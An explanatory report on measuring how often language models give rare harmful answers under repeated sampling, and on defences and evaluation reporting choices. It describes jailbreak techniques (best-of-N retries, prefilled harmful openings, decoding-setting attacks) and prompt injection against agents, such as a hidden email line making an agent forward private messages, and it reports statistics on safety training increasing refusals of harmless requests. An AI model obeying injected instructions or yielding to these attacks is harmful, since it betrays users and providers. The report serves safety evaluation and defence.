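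One test of the extreme-value method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. From a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests, the method forecast the risk from the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

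Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. Like forecasts of ASR@N, the method assumes that future requests resemble the test requests.

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their own estimates of p. If F(t) is the share of requests with a p of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a p above t is 1 − F(t)^n. They measured F on 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and accurately predicted the results for the other 70%. This was easier than forecasting a real deployment, because a random split puts different wordings of the same request in both groups. They took F directly from the data without extending its tail, so the method can't predict a p higher than any in the 30% sample.

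### Random inputs and random outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) estimates how often a particular token is a model's top choice when inputs are drawn at random from artificial sources, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. It uses greedy decoding, so only the input is random, not the answer to it. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion inputs, were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

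In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that produced the rare token, gave the best estimates. Activation extrapolation instead fits a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the token. One version splits each activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines parts from different activations, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Activation extrapolation was less accurate, but it doesn't require finding any input that produces the token. Wu and Hilton consider this an important advantage when such inputs are too hard to find. Their models had at most four layers and the outputs were single tokens, a much simpler case than estimating the probability of harmful answers.

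A newer method also estimates risk over random inputs, and needs no access to the model's weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a small model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into prompts. They measured how often these prompts caused extremely long answers. The method works in stages:

1. Send 1,000 prompts and keep the 10% with the longest answers.
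2. Make small random changes to those prompts until there are 1,000 again, all with answers at least as long as the cut-off.
3. Repeat until at least 10% of the answers exceed the target length.

Each completed stage multiplies the estimate by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, about a third of the answers reached 20,000 tokens after three stages, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 1 in 76.

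These figures depend heavily on the small model used to generate the prompts. Replacing it changed some results for other models by up to two orders of magnitude, and Eshra and colleagues say that the estimates don't show how often the behaviour occurs in real use. They studied only length and repetition. Applying the method to harmful answers would require a judge whose scores rise gradually as answers become more harmful.

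| Work | What varies at random | What the method estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | The answer to one fixed request | p for that request |
| Jones and colleagues | The requests, each with its own p | The highest p among many requests |
| Wu and Hilton | The input, with greedy decoding | The share of inputs that produce a given token |
| Eshra and colleagues | Mainly the prompt | The share of prompts that produce an extreme answer |

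### Other ways to estimate p for a fixed request

Importance sampling depends on finding a good unsafe model, so several researchers have looked for alternatives. The Weighted Ensemble method of Liu and colleagues uses only the real model, but pauses it at intervals to copy some partial answers and drop others. Suppose 100 partial answers each carry a weight of 0.01, and two of them look as if they may become harmful. The method could replace those two with 50 copies that each carry 0.0004, keeping their combined weight at 0.02, and thin out the other 98 to 50 that share the remaining 0.98. If ten of the copies and none of the other answers end up harmful, the estimate is 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4%. The estimate is right on average however the partial answers are grouped, but good grouping makes it more precise.

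Liu and colleagues compared Weighted Ensemble with Angell and colleagues' importance sampling method on Llama-3.1-8B, using three categories of harmful request and 1,024 samples per run. Averaged over five runs, the Weighted Ensemble estimates were off by 14% to 26%, and the importance sampling estimates by 31% to 129%. This is weak evidence against importance sampling, because the supposedly unsafe model it relied on gave harmful answers only 0.4% to 2.3% of the time, less often than the real model in two of the three categories. Harmful answers from the real model were also fairly common, at 0.25% to 3.8%. Plain sampling with the same number of answers would have had standard errors of roughly 7% to 28%, so neither method had a clear advantage over it.

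A stronger argument for Weighted Ensemble is that evaluators can reuse its samples if they change their definition of harm. In a test with toxic stories, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling. At the lowest threshold, the existing importance samples gave an estimate 58% too low, because the sampling model had concentrated on the original, narrower kind of story. The Weighted Ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%.

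Yang and colleagues instead train the unsafe model. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, adjusts the weights of a copy of the original model to make the event more common, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original. They tested it mainly on whether a chosen token appears in the answer, because they could calculate the true probability precisely, even at 1 in a billion. For probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation for training. On GPT-2, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The training requires a smooth signal that rises as the event becomes more likely. A token's probability provides one, but a signal for harmful meaning is harder to find.

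*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use weights. It blends the token scores of the real model with those of an unsafe version, measures how often several blends comply, and extends the trend to the real model. In tests, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the real model's share of the blend rose. If blends with 50%, 70% and 90% of the real model comply 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, extending the line to 100% gives a forecast of about 0.03%.

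On Qwen 3 4B, this method was used to predict which of the requests refused 100 times in a row would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. It did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. But the test scored how well the method ranked requests, which doesn't require accurate values of p. The importance sampling in this comparison also drew every answer from the fully unsafe model, without mixing or switching. The straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold for other models.

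*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses another method, Markov chain Monte Carlo. It generates a chain of answers, each a modified version of the last, and favours changes that lead towards the rare behaviour. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it never produced one, probably because small changes seldom lead from an ordinary answer to a very different rare one.

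### Judges, access and longer answers

False alarms can greatly inflate an importance-sampling estimate. In the three-answer example, a refusal has a weight of 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of a harmful answer. If the judge labelled just one refusal among the 100 samples as harmful, the estimate would jump from 0.01% to about 2%. With a low false-alarm rate, most estimates would be unaffected but a few would be far too high, so it makes sense to have a person read any flagged answer with an unusually large weight. Missed harm has a smaller effect, since a judge that misses half of all harmful answers halves the estimate.

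Angell and colleagues need the model's weights to build the unsafe version. Developers have the weights of their own models, but outside evaluators don't have them for most commercial models. Angell and colleagues suggest that access to token probabilities and the ability to write the start of an answer might be enough, but they have not tested this.

The method would be harder to use on reasoning models. The weight would have to cover the whole chain of thought, so small differences between the models would build up over far more tokens. Switching back early would help only if the opening of the chain largely determines the outcome. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers. Testing a conversation with several turns would require a simulated user, and the estimate would depend on how realistically that user responds to a refusal.

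## Making refusals hold across samples

Someone who can draw many samples will eventually find a rare harmful answer, so a defence has to make the harm probability p much smaller or limit the number of samples. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that ordinary safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. Developers can train the model further, change how the sampler picks tokens, or add checks around the model.

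### Training a model to turn back

For a request that the model usually refuses, p is roughly a product of two probabilities:

p ≈ P(harmful opening) × P(the answer stays harmful, given that opening)

Ordinary safety training mainly reduces the chance that an answer opens harmfully. Suppose 2% of answers open harmfully and 90% of those stay harmful. Then 1.8% of answers are harmful, and 100 samples have an 84% chance of including at least one. If more training cuts the 90% to 5%, only 0.1% of answers are harmful, and the chance over 100 samples drops to 9.5%. Over 1,000 samples, it is still 63%.

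Qi and colleagues tried to reduce the second factor by training the aligned Llama-2-7B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the model had to refuse immediately, and otherwise after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. It was trained to predict only the refusal, not the harmful text before it. The training also included harmless requests with the model's original answers, to limit changes to its other behaviour.

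| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied decoding settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| GCG prompt search, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG prompt search, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

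The model became only slightly less helpful, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But Beyer and colleagues' prompt search still got past the model's refusals on over half of requests when they drew 50 samples.

The ability to turn back also weakens as a harmful answer gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Gemma-2-9B trained this way the first 500 tokens of harmful answers. It refused within the next 50 tokens 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary version. This matters most when an attacker can write the start of the answer, because in random sampling a model that usually turns back early will seldom reach token 500 of a harmful answer.

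### Letting a model delete what it wrote

A model that stops partway through an unsafe answer has already shown the user some harmful text. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to write a special reset token when an answer becomes unsafe. The software then discards everything before that token and shows the user only what follows. The table gives the percentage of 1,033 test prompts that got an unsafe answer.

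| Model | One greedy answer | One sample at T = 1 | At least one of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training | 10.8% | 25.2% | over 80% |
| Gemma-2-2B, with resets | 6.1% | 7.6% | 39% |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary training | 5.2% | 14.4% | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B, with resets | 1.5% | 2.8% | 16% |

Testing with greedy decoding understates the benefit, especially for Gemma. Even so, the improved Llama model gave at least one unsafe answer in ten samples on about one prompt in six. The researchers started from base models and used fewer than 1,400 pairs of safety examples, so a commercial model would probably start from a lower rate of unsafe answers.

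The models sometimes discarded safe text when they reset, and users waited about a second longer for the first words on the safety prompts. The models almost never reset on ordinary prompts.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained models to delete only the harmful part of an answer. The model writes one token that names the problem and another that gives the number of tokens to remove. The software removes those tokens from the displayed text, and the model continues. During training, the model earned 1 point for a safe answer or a successful correction. It lost 1 point for a harmful answer with no attempt at correction, 0.5 for a needless deletion and 0.2 for a failed correction.

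The attack that varies decoding settings then succeeded on 3.7% of HEx-PHI requests and 1.0% of MaliciousInstruct requests. The drop is hard to measure because Sel and colleagues give the same starting rates that Qi and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B, but describe training Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from comparing different models.

A clearer test comes from within one model, where the success rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 24% to 1% after training but rose to 18% when the researchers blocked the deletion tokens. Most of the protection therefore depends on software that the provider controls. Someone who runs the model on their own computer could block those tokens or read the deleted text.

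### Lowering the odds throughout the answer

Other training methods try to make harmful tokens less likely at every position. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which introduces training examples in stages, measured this as

suppression = log P_unaligned(token) − log P_aligned(token)

for each token of an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average rose from 3.3 with a baseline method to 9.0. If these are natural logarithms, a typical harmful token went from being about 27 times less likely than in the unaligned model to about 8,000 times less likely.

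How far a method reaches can depend on which tokens it trains on. *SafeSteer* (2026) concentrates training on the tokens that matter most for safety. Using only the first position of each answer, it selected words such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". Using longer stretches of text, it also selected tokens related to the meaning of the request.

*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) found that, after standard safety training, bypassing the refusal opening raised attack success by 59 percentage points to 65% on Gemma-2-2B and by 40 points to 43% on Llama-3.1-8B. For most models, the increase was smaller when the training taught them a safe role.

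These tests measure depth, so they give only indirect evidence about repeated sampling. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested its training method directly against the best-of-N attack. With 7,200 attempts per request, the method cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 14% on Llama-2-7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma-2-2B. Two rival defences left it at 22% and 58% on Llama, but one called Deep-Refusal did better than the paper's method on Gemma, at 8%. So training can help models resist thousands of attempts, at least when the models are small and the attackers don't adapt the attack to the defence.

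Training a model to refuse more reliably often makes it refuse harmless requests too. After Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to commit to a decision before replying, it answered safely in 90.4% of multi-turn attacks, up from 59.9%. But it also refused 20.4% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, up from 10.0%. For Qwen3-8B, refusals of such requests rose from 7.2% to 26.4%. The safety gains were also uneven, and the trained Llama answered safely only 58.5% of the time against multi-turn attacks written by people.

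Safety training can also make a model worse at reasoning. Sun and colleagues compare the gradient for safety, g_s, with the gradient for reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part:

new g_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] × g_r

If g_s is (3, −1) and g_r is (0, 1), the new safety gradient is (3, 0). The safety update then no longer harms reasoning when training steps are very small, though larger steps could still harm it.

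### Refusal-gated decoding, step by step

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and control the sampler. The refusal-gated decoding of Howard and colleagues aims to stop a high temperature from turning a greedy refusal into an answer. It needs a list of known refusal openings, which combines a standard list, some handwritten phrases and between 2 and 20 openings learned for each model. For each prompt, it works as follows:

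1. The model starts a greedy answer, called the probe.
2. After each of the first three tokens, the software compares the probe with the list. "I" could still become "I cannot", so the probe continues. "Here" matches nothing, so the probe stops.
3. If the probe stops matching, the software discards it and samples an answer from the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
4. If the probe still matches after three tokens, the model continues it greedily. If it still matches when the answer ends or reaches the length limit, the user gets this greedy refusal.

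Across seven models at temperature 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of greedy refusals, while the gated method preserved 98.3%. For prompts that the model did not refuse, the gated method increased the median response time by 2.2% to 4.3%. Generating a full greedy answer first would have nearly doubled the median response time.

The gain is larger over repeated samples. Among prompts refused under greedy decoding, the share with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell from 14.5–38.2%, depending on the model, to 1.5–11.9%. When the gate detects a refusal, resending the prompt gains almost nothing because the model returns essentially the same text each time.

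Most of the remaining failures come from refusals that open in an unlisted way, for example by changing the subject or objecting to the request. The gate missed 20% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals and sent those prompts to ordinary sampling, where 21% of the answers were not refusals.

The method can reduce harm only when the model's greedy answer is safe. If the greedy answer is harmful, the software discards the probe and samples normally, so the harm probability stays the same. In the earlier example, where "Sure" has a 40% chance and every other opening leads to refusal, the greedy answer complies, so the gate leaves p at 40%.

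Greedy decoding would probably do little against best-of-N attacks, because each variation of the prompt has its own greedy answer and the attacker needs only one that is not a refusal. Hughes and colleagues' attack worked at temperature 0.

### Reweighting the first tokens

SafeDecoding (2024) can also change a harmful greedy answer. It shifts the probabilities of the first few tokens towards those of a second version of the model with extra safety training. Howard and colleagues applied it to the first two tokens of Llama-3.1-8B's answers at temperature 2.

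| Measure | Ordinary sampling | Refusal-gated decoding | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildJailbreak prompts refused | 71.9% | 75.7% | 93.4% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 93.0% | 91.9% | 70.9% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 88.5% | 86.5% | 56.2% |
| Harmless JailbreakBench prompts answered | 88.1% | 86.4% | 33.9% |

SafeDecoding refused many more harmful prompts, but it also refused most of the harmless ones in JailbreakBench. The comparison may be unfair to SafeDecoding, because the only suitable safety-trained version was made for Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1. Still, two tokens were enough to change whether the model refused on a large share of prompts, in both directions.

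### Checking an answer as the model writes it

A check made later in the answer has more text to work with. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that models often carry a strong internal signal that their own answer is harmful, even as they keep writing it. To bring out this signal, their method periodically copies the unfinished answer and adds the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. The model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens, and if it refuses, the real answer is stopped. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time after a 500-token harmful opening, whereas without it, refusals fell below 25% after a 100-token opening.

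A faster version applies a simple classifier to the model's activations at the added tokens. On Gemma-2-9B, it stopped nearly 100% of answers with 500-token harmful openings. Of two separate classifier models, Llama Guard 4 caught 91% to 95% and Granite Guardian caught 96% to nearly 100%, but Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 13% of responses to harmless MMLU questions. The harmful openings were long and explicit, so a disguised answer would probably be harder to catch.

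If a classifier checks only finished answers, the user may already have seen the harmful text. A streaming classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers include one that scores the partial answer at every token, according to Howard and colleagues. The user still sees any text displayed before the stop, unless the provider delays the text slightly.

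### What a 99% filter achieves

Suppose a request has a harm probability of 1%, and a filter catches 99% of harmful answers. The chance that an attempt produces a harmful answer that gets past the filter is then 0.01%, a hundredfold reduction. Over 100 attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls from 63% to 1%, but over 10,000 attempts it is 63% again. If the filter's errors are independent, the hundredfold reduction only means that the attacker needs 100 times as many attempts.

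Errors are often not independent. Suppose the filter catches every harmful answer to 99% of requests and misses every one for the other 1%. It still catches 99% overall, but an attacker who repeats a randomly chosen request 10,000 times now has only about a 1% chance of success. This correlation helps against an attacker who needs one particular answer, but one who can switch or reword requests may find a gap in the filter and then use it repeatedly.

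The classifier tested in *Depth, Not Breadth* had errors of this kind, because its misses were concentrated in 10 of the 100 requests.

The filter and the model may also fail on the same requests, because an unusual disguise that gets past the model's refusal training may get past the filter too. A filter that catches 99% of ordinary harmful answers could then catch a much smaller share of the ones attackers obtain.

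### Limits on attempts and accounts

A provider can limit attempts to stop attackers from getting past a filter by trying repeatedly. In the example with independent errors, a limit of 100 attempts would keep the chance of success at 1% per account. An attacker with 100 accounts would again have a 63% chance, so the provider would also have to recognise accounts that belong to the same attacker.

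The provider can also see unsuccessful attempts. For each harmful answer that gets past the filter, the attacker would on average receive 9,900 refusals and trigger the filter 99 times. Suppose the provider suspends an account the third time the filter catches a harmful answer. The attacker then succeeds only if the filter misses at least one of the account's first three harmful answers, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. This limit holds for any number of attempts and any value of p. If the filter's errors are independent, the attacker would need about 23 accounts for a 50% chance of success.

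The difficulty is false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a user who receives 3,000 harmless answers has about a 58% chance of at least three flags. Raising the threshold to 20 flags would almost eliminate mistaken suspensions, but would raise an attacker's chance of success to about 18% per account. People who regularly ask legitimate questions about toxins or computer security would probably trigger more false alarms, so the provider might need staff to review accounts before suspending them.

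These limits don't affect someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. That person can skip the filters and sample without restriction, so training is the only protection left. Further training can weaken that protection too, and Qi and colleagues found that their improved model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

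## Whether safety evaluations should report typical or worst-case samples

A provider deciding how many attempts to allow needs to know how the risk of an unsafe answer grows with each attempt. Measuring this requires sampling several answers to each request. The evaluator then has to choose whether to report the most common verdict, the average risk or the worst of N samples, and that choice can change which model looks safer.

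### What developers publish

Developers usually publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The results they give for repeated attempts are mostly for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent will read. For example, an agent summarising an inbox might obey a hidden line in an email and forward private messages.

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) argued for repeating such attacks. When it made 25 attempts instead of one against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Anthropic's system cards now give similar figures. The table includes two sets of results reported by The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*) and VentureBeat, and others from the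 system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026).

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 5, July benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 |
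| Claude Opus 5, September benchmark | 0.4% | 3.6% after 10, 4.8% after 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September benchmark | 0.1% | 0.7% after 10, 1.0% after 15 |

The rows don't form a trend, because the tests used different attacks and tasks. Even the two rows for Opus 5 differ by more than a factor of two after 15 attempts. Between July and September, the security firm Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark. Anthropic also began to require that outside testers leave on its blocking classifiers, which route some requests to an older model.

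The increase in attack success rate from one attempt to many shows how concentrated a model's weaknesses are. If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had the same 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The reported rate was 20%, which means that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

Some of these figures are uncertain because they are based on few successes. Fable 5.1's results include only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%. If every attempt carried the same risk, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5%.

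In a mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat, only Anthropic showed how prompt injection success grew with more attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. OpenAI later reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed by retrying. At least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusal, but only 8.5% of the time if the same requests always got through and the rest never did.

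Anthropic's own published results on malicious requests also don't show how failures are spread across prompts. Its evaluators gave the coding agent Claude Code 61 malicious prompts, ran each one ten times, and reported a refusal rate of 90.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. About 59 of the 610 runs did not end in refusal. Those 59 could come from six prompts that the model almost never refused, or from 59 prompts that each got through once. The share of prompts with at least one failure in ten runs would be 10% in the first case and 97% in the second. Anthropic could publish this share without extra sampling because it already has the data.

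In another test, Anthropic had a version of the model with reduced safety training run a simulated influence campaign eight times and reported the median score. The median reflects what the model can usually do, but someone who can run eight campaigns and keep the best one would care more about the highest score.

The law leaves developers to decide how many samples to take per request and whether to report the average or the worst. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for signatories to give evaluators enough computation for repeat runs, but neither specifies the number of samples or which result to report.

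### Worst-at-k and pass^k

Reliability researchers also report worst-case results. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, grades answers to health conversations against criteria written by doctors. Its worst-at-k score is the expected lowest grade among k answers to the same conversation, and OpenAI measured it for k up to 16.

A model's typical, average and worst-case scores can all be accurate and still differ widely. Suppose a model's answer scores 80 points 90% of the time and 20 points the other 10%. Its typical score is 80 and its average is 74. If we sample 16 answers independently, all of them score 80 only 18.5% of the time, so the expected lowest score (worst-at-16) is 0.185 × 80 + 0.815 × 20, or about 31.

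*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all k attempts. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or 43%. GPT-4o had a pass^8 below 25% on the benchmark's retail tasks. The better-known pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds, so it rises with k while pass^k falls.

If "success" means a safe answer, pass^k is the share of requests for which all k sampled answers are safe, which equals 1 − ASR@k. A customer who wants a dependable agent and an evaluator who worries about persistent attackers therefore need the same calculation, although the customer will probably care about a much smaller k.

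### The same attempts, counted two ways

Anthropic also reports results from Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to write better prompt injections. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic publishes the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. Some tests also added probes, which flag suspicious text before the agent acts on it. The first row comes from the July card and the others from the September card. Reasoning was switched on in all of them.

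| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker, with probes | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

In the first row, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in a third of the scenarios. A reader who saw only the 0.56% could easily think nearly all the scenarios were safe.

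In the computer-use results, Fable 5.1 failed on fewer attempts than Opus 5 but in more scenarios. Two attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario, and five succeeded against Opus 5, all in the same one. These counts are too small for either ranking to mean much, and Anthropic treats the difference as noise.

The worst-case count in the last two rows hides a real improvement. The probes stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but at least one attack still succeeded in each of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. The probes would therefore make a large difference against an attacker with one attempt, but almost none against an attacker with 200.

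### Two models whose ranking depends on the threat

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose Model A always answers 2% of harmful prompts and always refuses the rest, while Model B gives a harmful answer to each prompt with probability p = 0.001.

| Situation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at one prompt | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 attempts at the same prompt | 2% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 attempts at the same prompt | 2% | 63% |
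| 100 attempts, each at a new random prompt | 87% | 9.5% |
| Harmful answers expected from a million single requests | 20,000 | 1,000 |

Repeating a prompt never helps a user get an unsafe answer from A, because the outcome is the same every time. With B, each attempt adds a little risk, and B becomes riskier than A at 21 attempts. A limit of 20 attempts per person would therefore make B the safer model, even against someone who wants one particular answer.

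The fourth row shows that which model is more dangerous depends on what the attacker wants as well as how persistent they are. An attacker who would accept any harmful answer can keep switching prompts and does far better against A. B is the easier target only for an attacker who needs a specific answer and can make more than 20 attempts to get it.

The two models also differ in how easy their faults are to find and fix. An evaluator who tried 313 prompts once each (the size of the benchmark Angell and colleagues used) would expect about six failures from A and could examine those prompts. B would have a 73% chance of passing with no failures. Even if B failed once, fixing its response to that prompt would barely help, because every other prompt carries the same risk.

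Real models presumably lie between A and B. Most of the measured models have a few easy requests, many hard ones and a range in between. Evaluators therefore have to measure how close each model is to A or B, which neither a greedy pass nor a single worst-case figure will show.

### The case for reporting the worst of many samples

Attackers can retry, and they need only one success. Anthropic objects that real attackers rarely get hundreds of attempts, because they don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent and each failure raises the chance of detection. The position paper *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) similarly argues that a provider can more easily spot a jailbreak attack that sends many similar prompts than one that spends more computation preparing a single good prompt.

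Some attackers can get around this by making their failed attempts against one model and sending only the best results to another. In a test of agents that browse the web, Anthropic's evaluators developed attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and then used them on newer models. Without extra safeguards, 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded.

Prompt injection also lets an attacker spread attempts over many victims. Anthropic notes that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of working, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the thousand agents will obey it, although the risk to each victim is only 0.1%. The recipient should look at the single-attempt rate, and the provider should look at the chance of at least one success across all accounts.

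Another common argument is that large services answer billions of requests, so even rare failures will happen. Angell and colleagues rightly use it to argue that evaluators need to measure small probabilities, but for ordinary use at that scale, average risk is a better headline figure than worst-of-N. Suppose two models each answer a billion requests, with an average p of one in a million for the first and one in 100 million for the second. The first will give about 1,000 harmful answers and the second about 10. Both are practically certain to give at least one, so a worst-case figure would hide the hundredfold difference between them.

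A stronger argument is that ranking models by one greedy answer can put them in the wrong order. Some models that looked equal to or better than others under greedy decoding looked worse under brute-force sampling. The same problem affects comparisons between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on the model Vicuna. A rewriting attack that could collect up to 25 answers per request succeeded on 64% of requests, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, got one answer per request and succeeded on 32%. When each attack could collect up to five answers, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. The researchers had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

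Defenders of greedy tests can reply that these tests take little compute, are easy to repeat, and do measure a product that uses greedy decoding. Few chat products use it, yet Beyer and colleagues point out in their position paper that it was the dominant setup in robustness research. They recommend sampling several answers under realistic settings. Nguyen and colleagues would keep greedy decoding as a control but not as the only test.

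### The case against making it the headline

A worst-of-N figure never falls as N grows, so an evaluator can make almost any model look dangerous by sampling more, and a company can make its model look safer by choosing a small N. Stating N solves part of the problem. It also helps to choose N for a reason, such as the number of attempts an account can make before the provider suspends it.

Even a large N doesn't give the true worst case, because the strength of the attack matters too. When Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade, its success rate against Fable 5.1 in coding rose from 9.26% of attempts to 56.87%. The number of broken scenarios rose from 31 to 38 out of 40, although the number of attempts per scenario stayed at 200. Willison (2026) similarly says that 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated method would fail. A result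 like Shade's is more accurately described as the "worst of 200 attempts by this attacker" than as the "worst case."

Judge errors also accumulate, since each additional answer could trigger a false alarm. Evaluators can reduce false alarms by checking apparent successes again, as *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) did after hundreds of thousands of attempts on two Claude models. Rechecking takes little work when successes are rare. If a first judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers and an independent second judge wrongly confirms 1 in 100 of those, only 1 in 100,000 harmless answers is counted as a success. Two judge models may make the same mistakes, though, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

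Prompt injection tests can avoid most errors in judging answers. In Anthropic's browser test, a program checks whether the agent carried out the injected instruction, so no judge has to interpret an answer. Worst-of-N figures are therefore more trustworthy for tests of agents than for tests of jailbreaks that produce text.

A single harmful answer may also be useless to the attacker. Suppose that 1,000 answers include ten that give dangerous instructions, and only two of those ten would work. A worst-of-1,000 test would count this as a successful attack. But an attacker who can't tell which instructions work, and can try only one of the ten sets, has a 20% chance of picking one that does. An expert would choose better but also needs less help from the model.

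This objection is weaker when success is easy to recognise or happens immediately. An attacker who wants malicious code can run each version and see which one works. A successful prompt injection may send out private data or delete files immediately, and Gray Swan's benchmark concentrates on such irreversible actions. When an action can't be undone, one successful attack in 15 attempts is a serious failure.

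An ordinary user who asks a health question once wants to know how good the answer will probably be and how likely a bad one is. Worst-at-16 measures neither directly, but it is still useful for revealing very poor answers that an average would obscure. This matters in medicine because a few good answers to other people don't make up for a dangerous one.

These objections are good reasons not to use worst-of-N alone, but weaker reasons to leave it out, because most of them have a practical remedy and the average can't show how many requests would eventually fail.

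### What the main proposals cost and what they help decide

Researchers have proposed several ways to report more than one number. Most need more answers from the model, and one mainly needs more human judgement.

| Proposal | Cost | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Stability score | 20 answers per request in Larsen's study | Whether to trust results from single answers |
| Minimum sample count | 1 to 10 answers per request | What the model usually does |
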